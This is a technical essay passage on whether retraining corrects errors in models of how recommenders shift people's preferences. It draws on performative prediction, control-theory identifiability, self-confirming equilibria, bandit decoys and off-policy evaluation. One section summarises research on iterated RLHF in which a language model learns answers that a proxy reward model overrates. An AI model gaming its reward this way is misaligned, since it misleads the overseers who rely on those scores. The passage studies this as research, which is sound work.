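The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires the model's influence to be weak. Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* allows it to be strong, but assumes that it takes a particular form. Hardt divides behaviour into a *stable signal*, such as the quality of a video, and a response to the model's own prediction. A platform that expects people to watch a video for a long time will display it more prominently, for example, and they will then watch it for longer. Each refit follows the rule

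$$\text{next model} = \frac{a \times \text{stable signal} + b \times \text{current model}}{1+d}$$

The numerator is the average outcome when the current model is deployed, where $a$ is the strength of the signal and $b$ is the strength of the model's influence. A least-squares fit with unlimited data recovers this average exactly. If the operator adds a penalty of strength $d$ on large predictions, the result is divided by $1 + d$.

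The model stops changing when it equals $a/(1+d-b)$ times the signal. Each refit multiplies its distance from that point by $b/(1+d)$, so retraining converges whenever $b$ is between $-(1+d)$ and $1+d$.

Let $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.8$ and $d = 0$, and measure predictions in units of the stable signal. Starting from zero, the prediction goes to 0.2, then to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$, and eventually settles at $0.2/(1-0.8) = 1.0$. The table compares this case with two others that settle at the same value.

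| | $a=0.2$, $b=0.8$ | $a=0.5$, $b=0.5$ | $a=1$, $b=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model after 1 refit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Model after 2 refits | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Model after 3 refits | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Settled model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average outcome under the settled model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average outcome if the model predicted zero | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three settled models predict the average outcome perfectly, but only a fifth of that outcome is independent of the model in the first case, compared with all of it in the third. An anti-manipulation objective depends on the last row because it requires an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. The settled model and its predictive accuracy give no information about that row.

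### The evidence disappears as the model settles

Hardt shows that the ratio of two successive changes in the model, even in early refits, gives the strength of the model's influence. In the first column, the model changes by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so $b = 0.16/0.20 = 0.8$. Subtracting the model's contribution from the outcome then gives the signal's contribution, 0.2. The operator can therefore calculate the stable model after two refits, without waiting for convergence.

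Once the model has settled, both changes are zero and the ratio is undefined. In practice, sampling error makes the ratio useless well before that. After 20 refits, the next change in this example is only about 0.002, so sampling errors of 0.01 would hide it. The operator could still work out $b$ from archived copies of the early models, but only if people respond now as they did then.

Even a correct estimate of $b$ mixes several kinds of influence. People may watch a prominent video because it is easy to find, or because earlier recommendations have changed what they like. Hardt's rule gives the same $b$ in both cases, but an anti-manipulation objective should penalise only the change in preferences.

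### Stronger influence and the ranking of content

If $b$ is 1.5 instead of 0.8, the model grows without limit, starting with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95. A penalty of $d = 1$ makes it settle at 0.4, and $d = 3$ makes it settle at 0.08. The settled values depend heavily on the penalty, but the ranking of items does not change, because the model multiplies every item's signal by the same number.

Rescaling the model to a fixed size after every refit has a similar effect. For any $a > 0$ and $b \ge 0$, the rescaled model converges to the direction of the stable signal unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90 percent on display ranking and 10 percent on item quality, retraining will eventually rank items by quality. His conclusion does not cover the size of the predictions. An anti-manipulation objective also depends on that size, because it adds up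 how much an item is worth under different preferences.

Even the ranking may be wrong if some content influences people more than others. Hardt extends the rule to this case, and the formula for the settled model applies to each item separately. Suppose crime stories have a signal contribution of 0.2 and an influence of 0.8, while local news has a signal contribution of 0.5 and an influence of 0.2. Without a penalty, the model settles at $0.2/(1-0.8) = 1.0$ for crime stories and $0.5/(1-0.2) = 0.625$ for local news. Retraining has put crime stories first, although readers' independent interest in local news is 2.5 times as strong.

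A penalty of $d = 1$ restores the correct order, with 0.28 for local news and 0.17 for crime stories. But the model predicts only half of the observed outcomes. An operator who tuned $d$ for accuracy on the latest log would reduce it to zero and bring back the wrong order.

### Content that drops out of the log

Hardt's results assume *common support*, meaning that every kind of situation that can occur in a fixed reference population also occurs under every deployed model. A model can still change how often a situation arises, but with unlimited data this does not matter, because the best prediction for each situation depends only on the outcomes observed in it.

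The anti-manipulation loop can easily break this assumption. If the human-dynamics model marks crime stories as harmful, a decisive policy may stop showing them. The next log then contains no reactions to crime stories, so the update rule no longer applies to them. The refitted model's estimate for these stories comes from its starting values, older data or guesses based on other content, and the new log provides no way to check it. Retraining may still settle because no new data contradicts the estimate, but the settled value may be unrelated to the stable signal.

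For the baseline term, the log must include the kinds of whole reading histories that a random recommender would produce. It could include every type of article and still lack readers with long, evenly mixed histories. Mandal and colleagues need a related assumption when their learner works from logged data, namely that the deployed policy visits every state and action the best policy for the new environment would use, and none of them far less often than that policy would.

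Very rare content satisfies the assumption but is still a problem in practice. If an app fills a million places a month and gives crime stories one in 100,000 of them, the operator gets about ten observations of crime stories for each monthly refit. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and ten observations are too few to determine how those stories affect different readers.

### When people also change for other reasons

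Readers' interests also respond to elections, seasons and other media. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, include such changes by treating the data at time $t$ as a mixture:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

$D(\theta)$ is the response to the model, $P_t$ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and $\alpha_t$ is the share that comes from $P_t$. The stable model now changes over time, so retraining has to track it.

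A larger outside share makes the loop easier to stabilise. The condition on sensitivity becomes $\varepsilon < \gamma/\big((1-\alpha_{\min})\beta\big)$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest outside share in any round. If the outside share never falls below half, the permitted sensitivity at least doubles. Retraining can lag further behind the stable model when that model moves faster. If each refit halves the distance to the current stable model, and the stable model moves by one unit after each refit, retraining ends up at most about two units behind. If each refit removes only a fifth of the distance, the lag can reach five units.

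A model can keep up with the combined change without showing how much of it the recommender caused. Outside change also makes estimating $b$ from two refits unreliable, as Hardt acknowledges. The models 0, 0.2 and 0.36 imply $b = 0.8$ if the signal's contribution stays at 0.2. But the same numbers arise if readers' independent interest rises from 0.2 to 0.3 between the refits and $b$ is only 0.3, since $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.36$. An operator who assumed a constant signal would then overestimate the recommender's influence and penalise the recommender for a change that readers made on their own.

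## Which errors does retraining correct, and which does it preserve?

In Hardt's analysis, systems with very different amounts of influence can settle at the same predictions. An example with two unknown numbers shows that the same ambiguity can hide a recommender's entire effect on what people like.

### A wrong model with perfect predictions

Let $p_t$ be a reader's preference for partisan commentary, where 0 means indifference. Let $r_t$ be how partisan the front page is, where 0 is the balanced page that a random recommender would show on average. Suppose that preferences really change like this:

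$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + 0.2\,r_t$$

The reader's preference fades by a tenth at each step when the pages are balanced, and partisan pages push it back up. The deployed policy always recommends $r_t = 0.5\,p_t$, which adds back exactly what would have faded. The next preference is therefore $0.9\,p_t + 0.1\,p_t = p_t$, so the preference never changes.

The operator knows the form of the rule but not its coefficients, and fits $p_{t+1} = a\,p_t + b\,r_t$ to the log. In every logged row, $r_t$ is half of $p_t$, so the data determine only that $a + 0.5b = 1.0$. The true values, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, satisfy this equation, but so do $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0$, which would mean that preferences persist on their own and recommendations have no effect. Both models predict every logged preference perfectly, including any that the operator holds back for testing.

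The wrong model mispredicts the baseline. A reader who starts at 1 and sees balanced pages for ten steps will end at $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, but the model forecasts 1.0. Under the deployed policy the reader stays at 1.0, so the policy's true effect is a shift of 0.65. The measured shift is zero, so the objective does not penalize the recommender for keeping this reader partisan.

A longer log or a million more readers would not help, because $r_t$ would still be half of $p_t$, however much $p_t$ varied.

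Real recommenders respond to clicks, which depend partly on chance. A chance click makes the next page more partisan without any change in the reader's preference, which amounts to a small accidental experiment. To use it, the operator has to know how much of the variation in clicks is due to chance. That figure comes from the assumed choice model, and if it is wrong, the estimates of $a$ and $b$ will be wrong too.

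### What decides between the models

Every row of this table fits the log equally well.

| $a$ (persistence) | $b$ (influence) | Baseline after ten steps | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 (true) | 0.20 (true) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.05 | −0.10 | 1.63 | −0.63 |

The data can't determine which row to choose, so in practice the choice depends on the regulariser, a small penalty used in training to keep a model's parameters small, or, in Bayesian statistics, on the prior. A weak penalty on $a^2 + b^2$ selects the first row, which overstates the policy's influence. If the developer instead builds the model to predict the *change* in preference, the same kind of penalty pulls $a$ towards 1 and selects the row with no influence. A penalty on $|a| + |b|$ also selects that row. These choices determine whether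 the measured shift here is 0.89 or zero, though few engineers would regard them as decisions about manipulation.

When each refit starts from last month's parameters, training leaves them unchanged, whether or not they are correct, because the old model already fits the new log perfectly.

Outside knowledge can help a lot. If separate research suggested that such preferences fade by about 8 percent per step, the operator could set $a$ to 0.92 and estimate $b = 0.16$ from the log. The measured shift would then be 0.57, close to the true value.

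Whether retraining corrects the error also depends on what the operator does next. Suppose recommending half the reader's preference earns the most clicks today. An operator whose model has $b = 0$, meaning that the recommender has no influence, sees no reason to change that rule, so the next log is like the last one and the error survives. The first row's model exaggerates the recommender's influence, which makes the penalty large, so the operator might cut the rule from 0.5 to 0.3. The next preference would then be 0.96 of the current one, while the model predicts 0.92. The error would show up in the next log, and retraining on that log could correct it.

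That correction fails if the operator cuts partisan pages entirely. The new log then shows the true $a$ but contains no information about $b$. A model retrained from last month's parameters would keep $b = 0.4$, and the policy might avoid partisan pages forever. A fresh fit to the newest log, with a penalty on $a^2 + b^2$, would set $b$ to zero. The operator would then have no reason to avoid partisan pages, and the cycle could start again.

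### The same problem in control theory

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Engineers have long known that a system can be unidentifiable while a controller is running it. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, explain the problem for systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the controller's input and $w_t$ is noise. The controller tries to keep a weighted sum of squared states and inputs low, a problem called the *linear-quadratic regulator*. Its best long-run rule has the form $u_t = K x_t$, and under any rule of this form the data depend only on $A + BK$. For any matrix $\Delta$ and number $s$, replacing $A$ with $A - s\Delta K$ and $B$ with $B + s\Delta$ leaves that sum unchanged. In the news example, $s\Delta = -0.2$ turns the true pair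 (0.9, 0.2) into the wrong pair (1.0, 0).

Even an operator who found the optimal policy and followed it exactly would stop collecting the data needed to confirm that it was optimal.

An error that the data can't reveal is harmless if every model that fits the data recommends the same controller. Tsiamis and colleagues show that this condition usually fails for the linear-quadratic regulator. Unless $A + BK$ is zero, some undetectable change to the model changes the best controller. They mention one well-known exception, a controller that only minimises the variance of the state, with no penalty on its inputs.

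*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) analyzes the effect of such errors on *regret*, the total performance lost relative to a controller that knew the system from the start. In the worst case among systems close to a known model, regret depends on whether the changes that are invisible under optimal control also leave the optimal rule the same. If they do, a learner can keep its regret growing only with the logarithm of time; otherwise, regret grows with the square root of time, whatever method the learner uses. Between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000, the logarithm grows by half, while the square root grows tenfold. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) had already shown that logarithmic regret is impossible when the optimal policy is uninformative in this way, and that significant exploration is then necessary.

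Liu also proves that when $A$ is invertible, the harmless case arises only if optimal control already reveals the whole model, apart from redundant parameters. For example, $A$ is invertible in a model of a single preference that partly persists from one step to the next.

These theorems are about quadratic costs that the controller can observe, so they don't transfer directly to a recommender. The anti-manipulation problem is harder in one respect, because its objective contains the baseline, which in the news example depends on $a$ alone. An operator who wants to penalise preference shifts therefore needs to know the split between $a$ and $b$ even to score the policy already running, whereas an engineer can sometimes ignore the split because it doesn't change the best controller.

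A controller has to probe an uncertain system to learn about it, but it also has to act cautiously enough to keep the system stable, and too much of either interferes with the other. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace this conflict to Feldbaum's 1960 work on *dual control*.

### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

Economists study the same situation with people in place of controllers. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines such an equilibrium as one in which each player responds optimally to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, but nobody does, so no one sees evidence against them.

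Some false beliefs are much easier to correct than others. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) illustrates this with two invented economies. In one, a ruler sets a low tax in peacetime and a high tax in wartime, and peasants keep planting because the average is bearable. Revenue is 1 in peace and 4 in war, so an econometrician recommends the high tax all the time. When the ruler follows this advice, the peasants stop planting, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler discovers the mistake.

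In the other economy, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other. In the agency's data, welfare is therefore zero without a monopoly and averages 3.3 with one. If both refused, the investor would still invest in both and welfare would be 4 in each, but the agency never tries this. A false belief that a good policy is bad can last indefinitely because it keeps people from trying the policy, whereas trying a bad policy produces evidence that it is bad.

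The agency's data include refusals, but never by both countries at once. Even if each country independently refused 10 percent of the time, both would refuse together only 1 percent of the time. A news app's log has the same gap if it contains many balanced front pages but no reader who saw only balanced pages for months.

Repeated refitting can lead directly to such an equilibrium. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, an online lecture based on work by the economist Thomas Sargent, describes a government that believes it can lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and the public forecasts inflation correctly on average, so average unemployment is 5 whatever the government does. The government fits its model by least squares to data that its own policy produced.

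If the policymaker regresses unemployment on inflation, average inflation ends up at 5. If it regresses inflation on unemployment and inverts the result, average inflation ends up at 10. Both outcomes are stable under refitting, even though zero inflation would have been better than either. As with the regulariser in the news example, an apparently technical choice about how to fit the model determines how much damage the policy does.

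### Recovering what people liked at the start

The second term of the anti-manipulation objective values items by people's initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a condition under which a log determines these. In their model, a person's preferences $p_t$ and each item $q_t$ are vectors of length 1, and the person's rating of an item is the dot product $p_t \cdot q_t$. People then move towards items they like and away from items they dislike:

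$$p_{t+1} \;\propto\; p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of change, and rescaling keeps the preference vector's length at 1. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the recommended items span the space of preferences, a person's ratings distinguish their initial preferences from all others nearby.

Suppose readers differ in how much they like sport, politics and local news, and the app shows a reader only sport. The reader's ratings show how much they like sport. But as long as the app shows only sport, two readers who like it equally will give the same ratings, even if one also likes politics and the other also likes local news. Their ratings of a few articles about politics and local news would distinguish them.

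Dean and Morgenstern's proof assumes that the operator knows exactly how preferences respond to recommendations and that ratings contain no noise. They leave open what to do when the operator doesn't know these dynamics, or when preferences also change for internal reasons, which cause the baseline shift. Their theorem therefore lets an operator recover initial preferences only if the operator already has a correct model of how preferences change.

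Noise would matter a lot if logging started late. With $\eta = 0.1$ and one item shown repeatedly, a reader whose first rating is 0.5 reaches 0.97 after 20 showings and 0.999 after 40. A reader who starts at 0.3 reaches 0.90 and then 0.998. An operator whose log began at step 40 would have to infer the readers' quite different initial preferences from ratings that differ by about 0.002.

The same pull can make a wrong estimate correct. If the operator mistakes the first reader's rating of 0.5 for 0.97 and shows the item 20 times, the reader's rating will rise to match the estimate. Refitting the model on the latest ratings will then reveal no error. Dean and Morgenstern point out that a recommender seeking high ratings needs to learn very little about people in this setting, since almost any item they mildly like will eventually get a high rating.

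### Sorting the errors

Whether retraining corrects an error in the model depends mainly on whether the error leads the policy to generate data that contradicts it.

| Error in the human-dynamics model | What the next log contains | Likely effect of refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimates the harm of content that the policy shows | Many responses to that content | Correction, if the standard for judging responses is fixed |
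| Overestimates the harm of content that the policy avoids | No responses to that content | The error remains |
| Mistakes the policy's influence for natural change | No comparable people who escaped the influence | The error remains |
| Misjudges a baseline policy that nobody received | No histories like those the baseline would produce | The error remains, or changes for reasons unrelated to the truth |

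Retraining can correct an overestimate of content the policy shows while preserving an underestimate of content it avoids. Suppose that, after subtracting harm, a crime story is worth 0.5 and a travel story 0.7, but the model estimates them at 0.8 and 0.2. The policy shows crime stories, and if the harm is visible in readers' responses, retraining lowers the crime estimate to 0.5. That is still above the travel estimate of 0.2, so the policy never shows a travel story and loses 0.2 in value each time it shows a crime story.

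*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when this kind of trap exists. A *greedy* learner always fits the best model to its data, takes the action that model ranks highest and never experiments. A *decoy* is a wrong model that gives the correct value for the action it ranks highest, although a better action exists. The model with crime stories at 0.5 and travel stories at 0.2 is a decoy. If the set of possible models contains a decoy, the greedy learner has some chance of choosing the decoy's action forever. Otherwise, the learner's losses grow only logarithmically over time.

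The chance of getting stuck can be tiny or substantial. Suppose readers click on one kind of story 60 percent of the time and on another 50 percent of the time, and the learner tries each kind once. With probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, only the worse kind gets a click. The learner then estimates a click rate of zero for the better kind and never shows it again.

Variety among people can substitute for experiments. Slivkins and colleagues find that a greedy learner succeeds when the people it serves are diverse enough and their responses follow one linear formula. What it learns from travel enthusiasts then carries over to everyone else. When the only assumption is that similar people respond similarly, almost every case has decoys. Human preference change probably doesn't follow one linear formula, so an operator shouldn't count on diversity alone.

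A greedy learner that gets stuck on one action still eventually estimates that action's value correctly. An operator using the anti-manipulation objective may not learn the value of the policy it keeps running, because the log never records two of the objective's three terms. For example, the news policy that recommended half of each reader's preference could run for years without producing the data needed to calculate its score.

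**Influence without a comparison.** The data in the news example do not favour either explanation, so a refit need not mistake influence for natural change. It is likely to, though, because many models treat persistence as the default and an operator who believes a policy is harmless has no reason to vary it. The learned model in the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues also erred in this direction, although it did so by extrapolating from a log of random exposure.

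**Absent baseline**

A refit can still change the estimate of the third term, for example because the new log shifts other parameters of the same neural network, but the operator cannot tell from that log whether the estimate improved.

### Four rounds with a judge that does not change

Experiments on language models test the most optimistic row. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If this last step goes too far, the language model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, a failure called *overoptimisation*. In iterated RLHF, developers collect fresh judgements on the language model's latest answers and refit the reward model.

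Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this loop for four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every design. A fixed 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges. In each round, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a smaller reward model (70 million parameters in most runs) on these choices and optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They compared the smaller reward model's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 unseen instructions.

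Retraining corrected the reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance in designs that restarted the language model from its original version each round, and the gap between the gold score and the reward model's score had narrowed.

Pooling the judgements from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. Most of this gain probably came from the amount of data, since the pool held four times as many judgements by the fourth round. When Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, sampling from all rounds did only slightly better than using the newest data alone. Averaging old reward models or combining their scores gave no clear benefit with the smaller reward models, but combining scores worked almost as well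 as pooling the data when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every design. In each round, the distributions of the two models' scores diverged again when the language model's answers moved well beyond those in the reward model's training data, so optimisation kept exposing new errors at the edge of that data.

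A better reward model also did not always repair a damaged policy. When each round continued from the previous round's language model, using a sample of the pooled data, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Moving the language model partway back towards its earlier version helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable. A news app's operator could restart its policy in the same way, but readers would keep whatever preferences the old policy had given them.

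The conditions favoured correction because the gold judge applied the same standard in every round and scored whatever the language model produced. The answers also always varied, since a language model picks its words partly by chance. If the judge's standard had gradually shifted to reward the policy's flaws, the reward model could have learned the new standard, and the gap between the scores could have narrowed just as much. Wolf and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that retraining can correct errors about visible responses under a fixed standard. It has no bearing on errors about the baseline, because the judge scores answers and not what a user would otherwise have come to prefer.

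### When users adapt to the system

People who use a system regularly also learn how to get what they want from it, which changes which situations appear in the log. Banihashem, Collina and colleagues analyse a simplified model of this process in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (ICML 2026). In their model, the users and the AI have the same goals, but a prompt conveys only part of what a user wants. Users adapt strategically, and the developer retrains greedily, without experimenting.

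In every version of the problem, the system still has a positive probability of settling on a poor outcome because it explores too little. In some versions, it also ends up strictly worse than it began.

Suppose a chatbot treats "fix this paragraph" as a request for proofreading. Users who want a full rewrite learn to type long instructions, or they stop asking. In the next log, the short prompt comes almost exclusively from people who wanted proofreading, so retraining confirms the chatbot's interpretation, even if most people would have preferred to use the short prompt for rewrites.

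Retraining was more likely to correct the reward model in the RLHF experiment because the instructions came from a fixed dataset. No simulated user stopped making a kind of request after a bad answer, so the requests that would expose a mistake stayed in the data.

The positive probability of getting stuck may be very small, and a stylised model can't show how often this happens to real chatbots. The result still matters for anti-manipulation objectives because Banihashem and colleagues find the failure in a setting where nobody gains from misleading anyone. A penalty on preference shifts changes the policy's incentives but doesn't provide the observations that a greedy retraining loop never collects.

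## How much does randomised exploration help, and what does it cost?

An operator can collect the missing observations by choosing some of what people see at random, with known probabilities. This *randomised exploration* gives the log *support*, meaning that content the policy would otherwise avoid has a nonzero chance of appearing in it. Because the random choices don't depend on people's preferences, a later difference between people randomly shown different content is evidence that the content influenced them.

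### Adding noise to the news example

In the earlier linear example, the operator could not separate persistence ($a = 0.9$) from influence ($b = 0.2$) because the page $r_t$ was always half of the reader's preference $p_t$. Suppose the operator now adds a random amount $e_t$ to each recommendation, and other events in the reader's life change the preference by $w_t$:

$$r_t = 0.5\,p_t + e_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = a\,p_t + b\,r_t + w_t = (a + 0.5b)\,p_t + b\,e_t + w_t$$

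Readers with the same preference now see different pages by chance, and the differences in their next preferences reveal $b$. Let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation of $w_t$ (the outcome noise), $\sigma_e$ that of $e_t$ (the exploration noise) and $N$ the number of observations. The standard error of the estimate is then

$$\text{SE}(\hat b) \approx \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_e \sqrt{N}}$$

With outcome noise of 0.1, exploration noise of 0.05 and 10,000 observations, the standard error is $0.1/(0.05 \times 100) = 0.02$. The true influence of 0.2 is ten standard errors from zero, so we can clearly reject the model in which recommendations have no effect.

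The estimate of the baseline, $a$, improves too. If preferences vary widely, the log already determines $a + 0.5b$ almost exactly, so an error of 0.02 in $b$ means an error of only 0.01 in $a$. Within two standard errors of the truth, estimates of $a$ range from 0.88 to 0.92, and forecasts of the reader's preference after ten balanced pages range from 0.28 to 0.43, compared with a true value of 0.35. Without the noise, models with forecasts anywhere from 0.11 to 1.63 fitted the log equally well.

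In this example, the noise adds only 1 percent to the variance of each step's change in readers' preferences. But real influences may be much weaker and real measurements much noisier. Either an influence of 0.02 or outcome noise of 1 would require a hundred times as many observations for the same relative precision. Randomising the pages also doesn't validate the choice model used to infer preferences from clicks. If that model is wrong, the experiment may precisely measure an effect on clicking rather than on preferences.

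Control theorists have worked out how much noise is worth adding when the only aim is good performance. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show that, once the model is fairly accurate, the performance lost at each step grows with the square of its error. The error itself shrinks in proportion to $1/(\sigma_e\sqrt{T})$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, the total loss is therefore

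$$\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2} + T\sigma_e^2$$

where the second term is the cost of the noise. For 10,000 steps, a noise variance of 0.01 gives a loss of 200, and ten times more or less noise gives 1,010. The best variance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the total loss then grows with $\sqrt{T}$. According to *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020), no cleverer method of exploration can improve on that rate.

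An operator with an anti-manipulation objective probably shouldn't let exploration fade this way. People's responses change, so old experiments go out of date, and the operator needs an accurate baseline even when a more accurate one wouldn't change which policy is best.

### Weighting by logged probabilities

A recommender that chooses between articles can explore by sometimes picking one at random. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft service that does this. For each decision, it logs the context $x$ (what the system knew about the person and situation), the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the probability $p$ of choosing that action. *Inverse-propensity weighting* then estimates the average reward of any policy $\pi$ from $N$ records, even if nobody has deployed that policy:

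$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t) = a_t\}\; r_t}{p_t}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if $\pi$ would have made the logged choice and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $p_t$ gives more weight to choices that were unlikely.

Suppose a news app has 500 travel enthusiasts, who click on 60 percent of travel stories, and 500 other readers, who click on 20 percent. If everyone saw a travel story, 40 percent would click. But the app shows travel stories to enthusiasts with probability 0.9 and to the others with probability 0.1, so the log contains 270 clicks from 450 enthusiasts and 10 clicks from 50 others. The raw click rate is $280/500 = 56$ percent. Weighting divides each group's clicks by its probability of seeing the story, which gives the correct rate of $(270/0.9 + 10/0.1)/1000 = 40$ percent.

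The price of this correction is variance:

$$\text{Var}\big(\hat V\big) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r^2}{p}\right] - V^2\right)$$

Here $V$ is the policy's true average reward and $p$ is the logged probability of the choice $\pi$ would make. If $V$ is 0.4 and the app has 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.005 when $p$ is 1, 0.02 when $p$ is 0.1, and 0.06 when $p$ is 0.01. If $p$ is zero, we can't use the log to evaluate the policy.

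The method also depends on accurate records. Editors on the MSN news site sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues warn that typical systems log only the override. Delays can also distort the data, because quick clicks on clickbait arrive before slower signs of interest in other articles. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues' service waits a fixed time before releasing any record for training.

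### Why slow influences escape random slots

The anti-manipulation objective requires the preferences people would have after a history in which every recommendation was random. If each of the ten recommendations in a history is random with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten are random is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Among a million readers, the expected number of such histories is 0.0001.

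Weighting partly random histories doesn't solve this. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains that a history's weight is the product of a probability ratio for every step, and that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the app chooses among ten kinds of article, and its policy always prefers the same one. With 10 percent exploration, it shows the preferred kind with probability 0.91 and each other kind with probability 0.01. A random recommender would show each kind with probability 0.1, so each preferred article multiplies a history's weight by 0.11, and each other article multiplies it by 10. By the usual measure of effective sample size, about 3.5 billion ten-step histories from the app would be as informative as one from the random recommender.

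A common refinement weights each reward only by the choices that came before it. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found that this doesn't always reduce the variance, although under some conditions it makes the variance grow polynomially with the number of steps instead of exponentially. The refinement helps little with a preference measured after the tenth step, because all ten choices came before it.

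The alternative is to estimate the effect of one step and use the human-dynamics model to extrapolate. This works in the linear example because the same rule applies at every step, but the experiment does not test that assumption. Suppose crime stories harden readers' views only after five in a row, and exploration gives each slot a 1 percent chance of containing one. The chance that any given five consecutive slots all contain crime stories would be one in ten billion. A model fitted to scattered crime stories would probably predict that they have no effect on readers' views.

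### Randomising slots, sessions or people

Health researchers use a well-developed version of slot randomisation called a *micro-randomised trial*. A phone app might randomly decide, at many moments, whether to send someone a prompt to exercise, then measure what the person does soon afterwards. According to *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019), such trials often randomise each person hundreds or thousands of times. Researchers use them to estimate a *causal excursion effect*, which is the effect of briefly departing from the usual treatment rule. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) extends the estimates to choices among several kinds of prompt, which is closer to a recommender's problem.

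An excursion effect measured much later can be misleading about the baseline, because the deployed policy has been reacting in the meantime. In the linear example, making one page more partisan by 1 unit raises the next preference by 0.2. Nine steps later, the effect is still 0.2 if the deployed policy keeps tailoring pages to the reader's preference, and this is the effect that slot randomisation alone measures. If the reader sees balanced pages instead, the effect fades to $0.2 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.08.

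An operator can also randomise a whole session, or give a person random recommendations for months. The table compares designs for a million readers who each have ten sessions of ten slots. In every design, the app fills 10 percent of the slots at random, or about ten million.

| Unit of randomisation | Expected fully random sessions | Expected readers with only random sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | 0.001 | Practically none |
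| Session | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Person's whole history | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Only the last design lets researchers directly observe long-run preferences under random exposure, but it places the whole burden on a tenth of readers, who have a poor app for months. Slot randomisation spreads the burden so thinly that most readers may not notice it. For many purposes it makes sense to combine the two, using random slots to learn which content matters and a few random histories to check the long-run forecasts. Keeping a separate group on a fixed reference policy is a related design with its own problems.

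*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search-ads team combined two kinds of randomisation to isolate slow changes in behaviour. In studies lasting about three months each, the team kept one group of browser cookies, standing in for users, on a new ad policy. Every day it also drew a fresh group from cookies that normally received the old policy and showed them the new one for that day only. Both groups had the same policy on any given day, so differences in their clicks reflected past exposure. The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile interface by about half over two years.

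In a personalised feed, this comparison would mix two effects. The long-exposed group would have different habits, and the recommender would also show that group different content because it had learned from different clicks. To separate these effects, the operator would have to freeze the data used for personalisation. Long experiments also lose participants. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses unstable cookies and survivorship bias, which arises when the people who remain differ from those who left.

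### Random videos on Kuaishou

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a large public example of slot randomisation from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. The experiment involved more than 200,000 randomly selected users and the 7,583 videos left after removing advertisements and other spam. Whenever the app recommended a list of videos to one of these users, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one randomly chosen video in the list with one drawn uniformly from the 7,583.

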